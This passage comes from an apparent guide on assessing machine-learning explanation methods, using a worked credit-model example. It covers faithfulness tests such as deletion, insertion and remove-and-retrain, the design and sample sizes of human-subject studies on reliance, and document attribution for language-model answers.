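| N, D, M | 7, 4, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 0, 3, 3, 7 | 4.33 |
| D, N, M | 7, 3, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 3, 7 | 3.33 |
| D, M, N | 7, 3, 3, 0 | 2.00 | 0, 0, 4, 7 | 3.67 |

The ranking in the middle row is the best on deletion and the worst on insertion. Removing debt takes away all 4 points that it shares with the missed payment, so removing the new account next lowers the score fastest. But adding debt and then the new account raises the score by only 3 points, because debt adds no points without the missed payment.

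A random order would average 1.44 on deletion and 3.78 on insertion. The last ranking scores worse on both, even though its top two features are the ones that caused the decline. If the output is 1 for a decline and 0 for an approval, the same ranking gets the best possible deletion score, 0, and the highest insertion score of the three rankings (2/3, against 1/3 for the others). An assessor should therefore ask for the random-order scores and check that the test uses the output being explained.

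The assessor should also ask which parts are removed first. The deletion formula in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) removes the least important parts first and measures how much the output changes. A low score is good there too, but it means something different, namely that removing those parts changed the output little.

### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

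A photograph with thousands of pixels greyed out is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. If the model's output falls after deletion, the cause may be the loss of important information or just the unfamiliarity of the altered image.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this problem can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image network classified 76.68% of unaltered photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way got 63.53% right, so most of the useful information remained in the altered photographs.

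One remedy is to use less jarring replacements. Møller and colleagues follow the common practice of using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. They also describe using random values with the same average and spread as the input. Binder and colleagues used patches from a blurred copy in their occlusion test. None of these guarantees a realistic input, and a blurred patch may still contain some of the information the test is supposed to remove. An assessor can repeat the test with two kinds of replacement and check whether the same ranking scores best.

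### Retraining without the top-ranked parts

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more expensive remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method being tested.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

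The new network was trained on altered images, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. The explanation method probably found important pixels if the network's accuracy drops sharply, but it has failed if accuracy drops no more than it does after pixels are removed at random.

The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. Removing features in the worst possible order quickly lowered the original model's accuracy, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

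They then tested 18 variations of highlighting methods on three large collections of photographs, training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random ranking, and often worse. SmoothGrad didn't help. Two related methods did far better than random. One averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of an image, and the other uses the variance of the gradients over those copies.

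A weakness of the test, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network isn't the one the assessor wants to understand. The retrained network can learn to use information that the original ignored.

A method can also do well without any information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared removing random pixels with removing one random rectangle from photographs of birds. When they removed half of each image, the retrained networks classified 71% of images correctly with scattered pixels removed and 28% with a rectangle removed. Neither choice depended on the original network, but a rectangle can hide a whole bird.

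Song and colleagues then blurred real heatmaps, which makes the highlighted areas more blocklike. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later variant meant to correct some of the test's faults. An assessor should therefore compare a heatmap with both random pixels and random blocks of similar size.

### Models whose reasons are known

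An assessor can avoid some of these problems by testing the explanation method on a model whose reasons are already known, such as the credit model.

For image models, the developer can build a task in which only one part of each picture determines the label. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images containing more than one object, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good explanation method should highlight different objects in the same picture for the two networks, and the tested methods generally did.

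If an explanation method highlighted the wrong object, that would be strong evidence against the method, provided the network uses the right one. A network trained to recognise digits in images that also contain a shape might rely on the shape instead, so the developer should replace the digit and the shape separately and check that only replacing the digit changes the output.

An explanation method that passes a test on one model may still fail on the real model, which may be much larger or combine features in ways the test model didn't. The test should therefore resemble the real use. A lender could create artificial repayment records with a known interaction between debt and missed payments, train its own type of model on them, and see whether the method finds the interaction.

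### When explanation methods disagree

Two methods can give different explanations for the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Vascotto and colleagues cite a study of practitioners in which Krishna and colleagues found that the problem was sizeable but didn't propose a solution.

Two explanation methods can rank features in opposite orders. For the example applicant, removing one feature at a time gives 4 for debt, 4 for the missed payment and 3 for the new account, while Shapley values give 2, 2 and 3. The rank correlation between them is −1, the lowest possible value. Both calculations are correct, so an assessor can't conclude from the disagreement that either method is faulty.

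Vascotto and colleagues propose combining the rankings from several methods, which may reduce noise when the methods address the same question. In the credit example, however, averaging the two rankings leaves all three features tied, which doesn't answer either question. The developer would do better to say which question matters and choose the method that answers it.

### When the tests disagree

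Faithfulness tests can also contradict each other. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give an example with four yes/no features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three explanations under three tests:

- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the changes an explanation predicts and the changes in the model's output.
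- Sufficiency is the drop in the output when only the top-ranked features remain (the top two here).
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing those features.

| Attributions | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

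Each explanation wins one test, so a developer could make any of them look the most faithful by choosing the test.

Shanklin and colleagues examined eight such tests and found they differed in which altered inputs they used, which model responses counted in an explanation's favour, and how they combined the results. In the credit example, a test that removes one feature at a time favours the attributions 4, 4 and 3. A test that removes all three together, which lowers the score by 7, favours 2, 2 and 3.

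They argue that these differences arise partly because "faithful" is ambiguous, not only from measurement error. An explanation is faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of attributions doesn't specify the claim. It could mean that the output depends on the top features, that those features are enough to produce the output, or that the attribution scores predict how the output changes when someone changes the features. Which claim to test should depend on how the explanation will be used.

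The main case is the notice US lenders send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation but left the notice requirements in place.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons given for a denial, with an approved applicant as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues also support comparing against an approved applicant, preferably one close to the approval threshold, because the denial notice should show where the rejected applicant fell short.

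They are less sure about how to treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the risk only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. If the record of high credit use were a mistake, correcting it would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice, but the applicant would have no particular reason to check it.

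Removing one factor at a time would catch this case but miss either-or penalties. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open how lenders should rank such reasons. Their approach is sensible, but it gives developers some freedom to pick a convenient test and justify it afterwards. An assessor should ask developers to choose and justify the test before they see the results.

### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot show

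Some conclusions don't follow from an attribution even when it is calculated perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions and the average baseline output add up to the model's output. It is linear if, for any model that adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

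The theorem says that these attributions alone can't guarantee a better-than-random answer to questions such as whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, or whether changing it would have any effect. It applies under these conditions:

- The model could be any of a fairly flexible class, such as neural networks of reasonable size. Linear models are too simple, and attributions do identify their behaviour.
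- The feature can vary continuously around the case. Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof would work for features with more than a few separate values.
- The baseline includes values outside the range the question is about, as a black image usually does.
- The answer has to be reliable for every model in the class, not just for most of them.

Two models that score applicants on debt alone show why. Suppose debt runs from 0 to 1, the baseline is 0, and an applicant has a debt of 0.5. The first model's score is 4 times the debt, so the applicant scores 2. The second model's score rises steadily from 0 to 3 at a debt of 0.4, then falls by 1 for each further 0.1, so the applicant also scores 2. Both models give 0 at the baseline, so any complete method attributes 2 to debt in both. But a little more debt would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second.

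The attribution depends partly on how the model behaves for inputs far from the applicant's, and this can hide how it behaves for nearby inputs. A plain gradient would distinguish the two models, but only by their response to very small changes in the input.

People do make the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result. The criteria may have had no effect, but the Shapley values couldn't establish that.

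The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also report average-case failures for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

One recommended way to test an explanation is to state the question precisely and then run the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. A lender that wants to know whether less debt would lead to approval can submit the same application with lower debt values. This takes more work when several features have to change together, but it tests the claim directly.

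## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still not help anyone. The credit model's formula is completely faithful, but a loan officer who receives it may not make better decisions. To find out whether an explanation helps, the lender has to give it to people and measure how well they do a task.

### What each level of evaluation can show

The three levels of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is, so they support different claims:

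| Level | What the lender might do | What it could then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded (real users, real task) | Loan officers decide on applications with and without explanations | The explanations improve these officers' decisions |
| Human-grounded (often lay people, simplified task) | Members of the public read an explanation and predict the model's decision | People understand the explanations well enough to predict the model |
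| Functionally grounded (no people) | Count the features in each explanation | The explanations are short |

Application-grounded evaluation is the most expensive, so Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a version in which experts do a simpler or partial task. They recommend comparing the software's explanations with ones that people write. For instance, a senior underwriter could write a sentence of reasons for each test application. If those notes helped officers much more than SHAP values did, the lender would know that better explanations were possible.

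In a human-grounded evaluation, people might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. For example, someone who reads that a loan application was "declined because of high debt and a missed payment" should be able to say that the lender would have approved it without the missed payment. Success shows that people understand the model, but not that they would make better lending decisions, because a person can predict a model's mistakes without recognizing them as mistakes.

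Doshi-Velez and Kim think functionally grounded evaluation is most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model or explanation. It can also suit an immature method, or a case where experimenting on people would be unethical. The difficulty is choosing a good measure to stand in for those experiments. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) scored explanations of a fraud model by how well they matched the features that fraud analysts considered important. TreeInterpreter's explanations averaged 2.21 on fraudulent transactions and 1.28 on legitimate ones, while LIME's averaged 2.05 and 1.22. In interviews, the analysts said that all the features could be about equally important in a legitimate transaction. The low scores may therefore reflect a poor measure for those cases more than poor explanations.

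### How few papers include people

Most research on explanations doesn't test them at either of the two levels that involve people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched for papers with explainability keywords and found 18,254. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study. Some of the other papers probably contain no claim that their methods help people, and a keyword search can miss studies that use different words. Even so, a developer who says research has shown a method to be useful should have to name the study.

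Medical imaging has a similar gap, although its users are easy to identify. *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 68 articles about transparent models. Only 30 specified who the users were, and three evaluated the model with them. None reported that the developers had researched users' needs before building the model.

### Designing the test

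The lender should first define a task that it can score. "Help loan officers" is too vague, while "approve or decline each application within five minutes, using the file and the model's recommendation" is specific enough. Scoring also requires correct answers. The lender knows how its past loans turned out, but a test built from them would leave out the applicants it turned down.

The most important comparison is between people who see the model's output with an explanation and people who see the output alone. If a lender compared loan officers who had the model and its explanations with officers who had neither, it could mistake a benefit of the model for a benefit of the explanations. It should assign officers to the groups at random, because volunteers for a new tool may already be better at the job. A third group, without the model, would show whether the model itself helps.

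*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a comparison of this kind, in which analysts reviewed transactions for possible fraud. In one condition, analysts saw the transaction data and the model's fraud score. In others, they also saw an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for decision trees) or TreeInterpreter. The researchers also planned to compare these methods with an improvised one, which they expected to be worse.

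Faulty explanations are a useful control, because people might respond to the mere presence of reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used faulty explanations for ten cases, made by shuffling the contributions among the features. The doctors weren't told. A lender could do the same with test applications. If loan officers did equally well with shuffled reasons, the content of the real reasons probably wasn't helping them.

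The test also has to include cases where the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit but acknowledges that it only used cases with correct advice. Anyone who followed all the advice would have got every case right, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped people recognise bad advice.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* uses a more realistic design. Doctors assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, using a mannequin and patient data, while an experimenter played the nurse. An AI recommended treatments, some safe and some unsafe. The researchers first tried the cases on other doctors, who agreed with the safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time. This check was sensible because people can't fairly be blamed for following "wrong" advice that experts would accept.

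Before collecting results, the lender should choose its main measure and register it publicly or with the assessor. Otherwise it could measure accuracy, speed, confidence and satisfaction, and report whichever improved. To measure appropriate reliance, the lender can record how often people follow the model when it is right and how often they overrule it when it is wrong. Speed can matter too, because an explanation that saved time without lowering accuracy would be worth having. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) measured fraud analysts' decision time, accuracy, recall (the share of frauds they caught) and false positive rate (the share of legitimate transactions they wrongly treated as fraud).

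People who agree with the model may have reached the same answer without it. Researchers can check this by asking people for an answer before and after they see the model's advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) did this in an experiment with 50 prediction tasks. Its measures included the share of correct final answers when the person and the AI had initially disagreed, which is when the advice could change the decision.

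### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose officers now make the right decision 70% of the time, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 80%. With a two-sided significance level of 5% and 80% power, the usual approximation for two groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, which is the chance of detecting a real rise of this size. So the lender needs about 290 independent decisions in each group. To detect a rise from 70% to only 75%, it would need about 1,250.

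Decisions by the same officer aren't independent, because a careful officer tends to be careful every time. If each officer judges m cases and the correlation between results from the same officer is ρ, the lender should multiply the number of decisions needed under independence by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten cases per officer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The lender then needs about 550 decisions per group, from 56 officers instead of 29.

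Three professional analysts took part in each of the two fraud-review experiments. They could judge many transactions, but three people are too few to show how analysts in general would respond. Application-grounded tests often have this problem because experts are scarce and their time is expensive.

A test designed to measure overall accuracy may also be much too small to measure how often people correct the model's errors. To detect a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of errors corrected, the lender would need about 353 model errors in each group. If the model is wrong in 20% of cases, each group would need roughly 1,760 decisions, before any adjustment for repeated decisions by the same person.

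The lender can save effort by including more errors than officers would normally see. It should then report the results for correct and incorrect outputs separately and weight them by how often each occurs in practice. But officers who notice the extra errors may become more suspicious of the model than they would be at work.

### When accuracy rises but error-catching collapses

The following results are invented. A model recommends one of two decisions in each of 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. One group of people sees only its recommendations, and the other also sees explanations:

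| Correct decisions | Model alone | People without explanations | People with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 cases) | 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Model wrong (20 cases) | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| All 100 cases | 80 | 76 | 78 |

A developer could truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 78%. But with explanations, people corrected only two of the model's 20 errors, compared with eight without them. If the lender employs people to catch errors, the explanations have made them much worse at it.

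People without explanations overruled the model 20 times and were right to do so eight times. People with explanations overruled it only six times. If the first group had given up 14 of its 20 overrides at random, it would have avoided 8.4 mistakes and lost 5.6 corrections on average. The group with explanations made eight fewer mistakes and six fewer corrections than the first group, which is almost the same. The explanations made people overrule the model less often, but there is no sign that they helped people judge when to overrule it.

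Explanations also improve accuracy only if the model is right often enough. With explanations, people followed correct recommendations 95% of the time, up from 85%, but corrected wrong ones only 10% of the time, down from 40%. If those rates stayed the same but the model was right in only 60 of 100 cases, people would get 67 right without explanations and 61 with them. At these rates, explanations raise accuracy only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. If a lender's model gets worse during a recession, explanations that used to help could start to do harm.

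Both groups also do worse than the model alone. The lender may still have good reasons to involve people, such as a legal duty or information missing from the data, but this test provides no evidence that people improve accuracy. An assessor should always ask for the model's own score, because comparing only the two groups doesn't show whether either does better than the model.

### Clear models and apartment prices

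In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether showing people how a model works helps them use it. Across four experiments with 3,800 participants, lay people estimated New York City apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. Every version made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

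In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online practised on 10 apartments and then judged 12 more. People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last two apartments had unusually many bathrooms for their size. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced both apartments too high. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula corrected the price less and made worse estimates than people who couldn't, even though the formula contained the information they needed to spot the error. A second experiment with 750 people and prices ten times lower gave very similar results.

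These results show why measuring how well people predict a model can't replace measuring how well they make decisions. They also show the weakness of asking people how confident they feel. In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula reported 0.25 points more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than those who saw the eight-feature black box, but their estimates were just as far from the model's predictions.

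The third experiment asked people for their own price before showing them the model. The researchers used the two answers to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |model's answer − first answer|

Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $800,000 and settles on $700,000 has a weight of 0.5. Results for the simple formula and the eight-feature black box again did not differ meaningfully. However, people who saw a formula corrected errors better than in the earlier experiments, possibly because they had looked at each apartment before the formula distracted them.

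In the fourth experiment, some people saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. With the note, people who saw the formula did almost as well as those who didn't. This supports the researchers' explanation that too much information had made people overlook unusual cases. A lender could therefore flag unusual applications, or ask officers for their own view first. It would need to test either change on its own staff, since valuing an apartment once for an online study is very different from assessing loans every day.

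### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect experts from a biased model. They randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged each patient's likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

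Each clinician first saw two cases without AI. They then saw six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also received image-based explanations. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the predictions changed it as follows:

| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
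| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

For the standard model, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.5 to 5.2 points without explanations and 2.0 to 6.9 with them. The intervals overlap heavily, so the extra 1.5 points is weak evidence that the explanations helped.

The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 of those points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The benefit was not statistically significant, though a modest one remains possible. Even the top of the interval is well below the full loss.

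The explanations contained a warning sign. They explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. So a heatmap can expose a shortcut to researchers looking for one without alerting a clinician trying to diagnose a patient. Developers who have used heatmaps to find faults shouldn't assume users will find the same ones.

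The study's experts had a realistic but simplified task, since they read about patients instead of treating them. They also saw the biased model in half of their AI cases. This design is good for measuring harm from bad predictions, but the lost accuracy applies to those cases and doesn't estimate the average effect of AI in hospitals.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment in which heatmaps also added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose significantly with the predictions, from 82.5% to 87.7%, but the further rise to 88.5% with the heatmaps was not significant. Because the heatmaps came last, practice could explain some of that final rise.

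### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

Recent models can write their reasons in ordinary language, which may be easier to use than a formula or heatmap. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested such explanations on 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Participants decided whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the overall advice. Others also saw the model's separate judgements based on the photographs and the technical details. Half of each group also received written explanations.

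Explanations raised accuracy, as the researchers had predicted before the experiment:

| Accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Overall advice plus the two separate judgements | 63.1% | 66.9% |

The difference averaged about three points and was statistically significant in the preregistered one-sided test. When the advice was right, people followed it 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. When it was wrong, they overruled it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So the explanations helped people follow good advice more often, but there is no evidence that they helped people detect bad advice.

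As in the invented example, every group did worse than the model alone, which would have scored 75%.

Showing the separate judgements had a clearer disadvantage. It led people to follow correct advice more often (74.7% of the time rather than 69.8%) but to overrule wrong advice less often (35.8% rather than 41.9%). People were more likely to follow the advice when they saw that the two judgements agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. Lenders who show staff several scores from one model could falsely reassure them in the same way.

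The study is also a good example of how to report a small effect. Mishra and colleagues state that they had 80% power to detect an average difference of 3.7 points, so they don't treat smaller nonsignificant differences as proof of no effect. They repeated the main comparisons using one accuracy score per person, to avoid counting each person's 16 decisions as independent, and got similar results. They also found that difficulty varied considerably between cars, while people's overall accuracy varied little more than chance would produce. A test with many participants but only a few cases can therefore be unreliable.

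### What the combined evidence shows

Single experiments differ in their tasks, models and participants, so it helps to combine their results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses the difference in each comparison as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between the means of two groups.

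People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. A developer therefore can't assume a benefit just because a system provides explanations, though some explanations may still help, since these results are averages over very different studies.

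Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people did two tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, while people looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A lender should therefore measure how well its officers decide without the model before expecting explanations to help them catch errors.

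The same researchers updated the evidence for generative AI in October 2026 with *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents selected 420 papers and extracted 1,955 comparisons. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

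That is the most encouraging result for explanations so far, but it doesn't show that they caused the gains. Studies with explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. The measure also compares people who have AI with people who don't, so it could rise because explanations led people to follow a good model more often. The automated process also needs more checking, because the researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage.

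The newer analysis also found that people recruited through online work platforms tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant difference between types of participant. An assessor should be cautious about applying results from online workers to loan officers, whether or not those results show a benefit.

### When explanations do help

Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which feature-importance explanations led people to accept correct advice more often without accepting wrong advice more often. They cite another in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect outputs specifically. These results are closer to appropriate reliance than a general rise in agreement would be, and they show that explanations can improve decisions under some conditions.

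One plausible condition for an explanation to help people is that they can check it against something else. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim than on whether they receive an explanation. If a credit model's explanation includes a missed payment, a loan officer can check the bank record and discover a clerical error. The officer can't do this if the only explanation is "high-risk profile."

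Other designs try to make people think before they accept advice. According to Mishra and colleagues, such designs reduce overreliance but require more effort. For example, the lender could ask officers for a decision before they see the model's recommendation, and test whether the extra corrections are worth the time.

The type of explanation may also matter, but the choice of measure is important. One experiment in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or another highlighting method. The counterfactual group scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants weren't medical experts, and higher trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. The result doesn't support a lender's claim that counterfactuals lead to better decisions.

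### Contests to find a planted fault

Developers use explanations too, and one of their main tasks is finding faults. A lender can test whether an explanation tool helps with this by planting a fault in a model and asking teams to find it. The lender then knows the right answer, which is not the case with most real models.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should first narrow a goal like "debugging" to a particular kind of fault. In their example, a model recognises a tennis racket partly because a person is also in the picture. Researchers can then test whether a tool exposes that mistake, and should also check whether a simpler tool is good enough. An earlier study found that showing the model's confidence was competitive with dedicated explanation methods for helping people make decisions with AI.

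For the credit model, an organiser could include a third neuron, h3 = max(0, N − D − M), and add its output to the risk score. It is active only for applicants who have a new account but no high debt or missed payment. Their score rises from 3 to 4, so the lender declines them but still approves people who have both a new account and high debt.

A team that studied only the example applicant might easily miss this fault, because the new neuron is inactive for that applicant and removing one feature at a time gives the same results as in the original model. Trying all eight combinations of features would reveal it immediately. With dozens of features, trying every combination would be impractical, and a good explanation tool might help substantially.

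In a fair contest, teams with and without the tool get the same time to look for the fault, and the organizers write a rule in advance for what counts as finding it. The rule might give partial credit for an answer like "The model treats new accounts strangely." Some models should have no planted fault, because otherwise a team could do well by reporting every oddity it noticed.

If only a few teams take part, success shows that people can find the fault, but not that the tool helped them. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60% would take about 94 independent attempts per group. Each team can examine several models, but its attempts will then be correlated, as an officer's repeated decisions are.

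Teams in a contest also know there may be a fault to find, so they probably search harder than developers do before an ordinary release. The organiser can plant only faults that somebody has thought of. The pneumonia model learned its mistake from the effects of the doctors' treatment, a kind of fault few organisers would have thought to imitate.

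## Answering the checklist for a large language model

The credit model has only eight possible inputs, so an assessor can try them all. A large language model accepts any text and may write several hundred words in reply. Developers can still offer the same four kinds of evidence about it, but they have to adapt each one.

Suppose the lender rents a language model to help loan officers read application files. An officer asks whether an applicant's missed payment should count against them, and the software gives the model three documents along with the question:

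- A: a letter in which the applicant's bank admits that it caused the missed payment by mistake
- B: a note of a phone call in which the bank admitted the same mistake
- C: the lender's policy of disregarding payments missed because of a bank's mistake

The model replies: "The missed payment should not count. The bank caused it, and the lender's policy excludes bank errors."

### Ranking documents instead of features

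Free text has no fixed list of features to rank, so the developer compares parts of the prompt instead, such as the instructions, the question and each document. This is especially useful for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt.

The simplest method is again to remove one document at a time, which is called leave-one-out:

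score of document i = v(all documents) − v(all documents except i)

v is 1 if the model still gives the same answer and 0 if it doesn't. Assume the model needs the policy and at least one account of the bank's mistake. Removing A or B alone doesn't change the answer, because the two contain the same information, but removing C does. A developer who removed only one item at a time might report that the evidence of the bank's mistake was irrelevant, although removing A and B together would change the answer.

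*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem with near-identical sources of training data. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that Shapley values give two such duplicates equal, nonzero shares. For the three documents, C completes the necessary set in four of the six possible orders, and A and B in one each:

| Method | A | B | C |
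|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one document | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Weighted sum fitted to all eight combinations | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Repetition like this is realistic. According to Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, content that helps answer a question may turn up in several retrieved documents, in the same or different words. Shapley values handle the repetition better than leave-one-out, but *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) warns that calculating them is feasible only for small numbers of documents. *ContextCite* (2024) tests only a random sample of the possible combinations. *SelfCite* (2025) explains that ContextCite works much like LIME, but removes random sets of sources, such as sentences, and measures how probable the original answer is each time. It then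 fits a weighted sum, with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights. In its developers' tests, ContextCite beat the methods they compared it with, even with only 32 altered prompts. The last row of the table shows a simplified version with no penalty. A strong penalty would set the smaller weights of A and B to zero before that of C, so even this method can hide repeated evidence.

An assessor should also ask the model the same question without any documents. If the answer does not change, the model may be relying on its training data or guessing.

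Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a customer who can't see the probabilities has to run each version of the prompt many times and count how often each answer appears. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% in how often an answer appears takes about 59 runs of each version, by the formula used earlier for loan officers' decisions.

### Naming the words to explain

Highlighting for a language model has to be linked to the words of the answer it explains. In the example, A and B support the claim about the bank and C supports the claim about the policy, so a single heatmap for the whole answer would mix up the support for the two claims. ContextCite's developers therefore explain individual statements, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* calculates a value for every document and every output token (a word or piece of a word).

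A 1,000-word prompt and a 300-word answer form 300,000 pairs of one prompt word and one answer word. An explanation that covered every pair would be unreadable, so the assessor should choose which statements in the answer the developer explains.

A language model also writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input. If the answer mentions "the bank's mistake" again, the model could be copying the phrase from its own earlier sentence. If the developer removes documents A and B but keeps that sentence, the phrase may remain just as probable, even though the claim originally came from those documents. The developer should therefore record whether the test held the earlier part of the answer fixed.

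Finally, the model can misread a document, so a highlighted passage may have influenced a statement without supporting it, and the officer still has to read the letter to check.

### Internal evidence and longer tasks

Getting evidence about a model's neurons, learned features or circuits requires its weights or the provider's help. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that only five of 13 companies had released their flagship model's weights. Most providers instead sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text and receive a reply. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that buyers often have to judge models by observed performance and documented behaviour.

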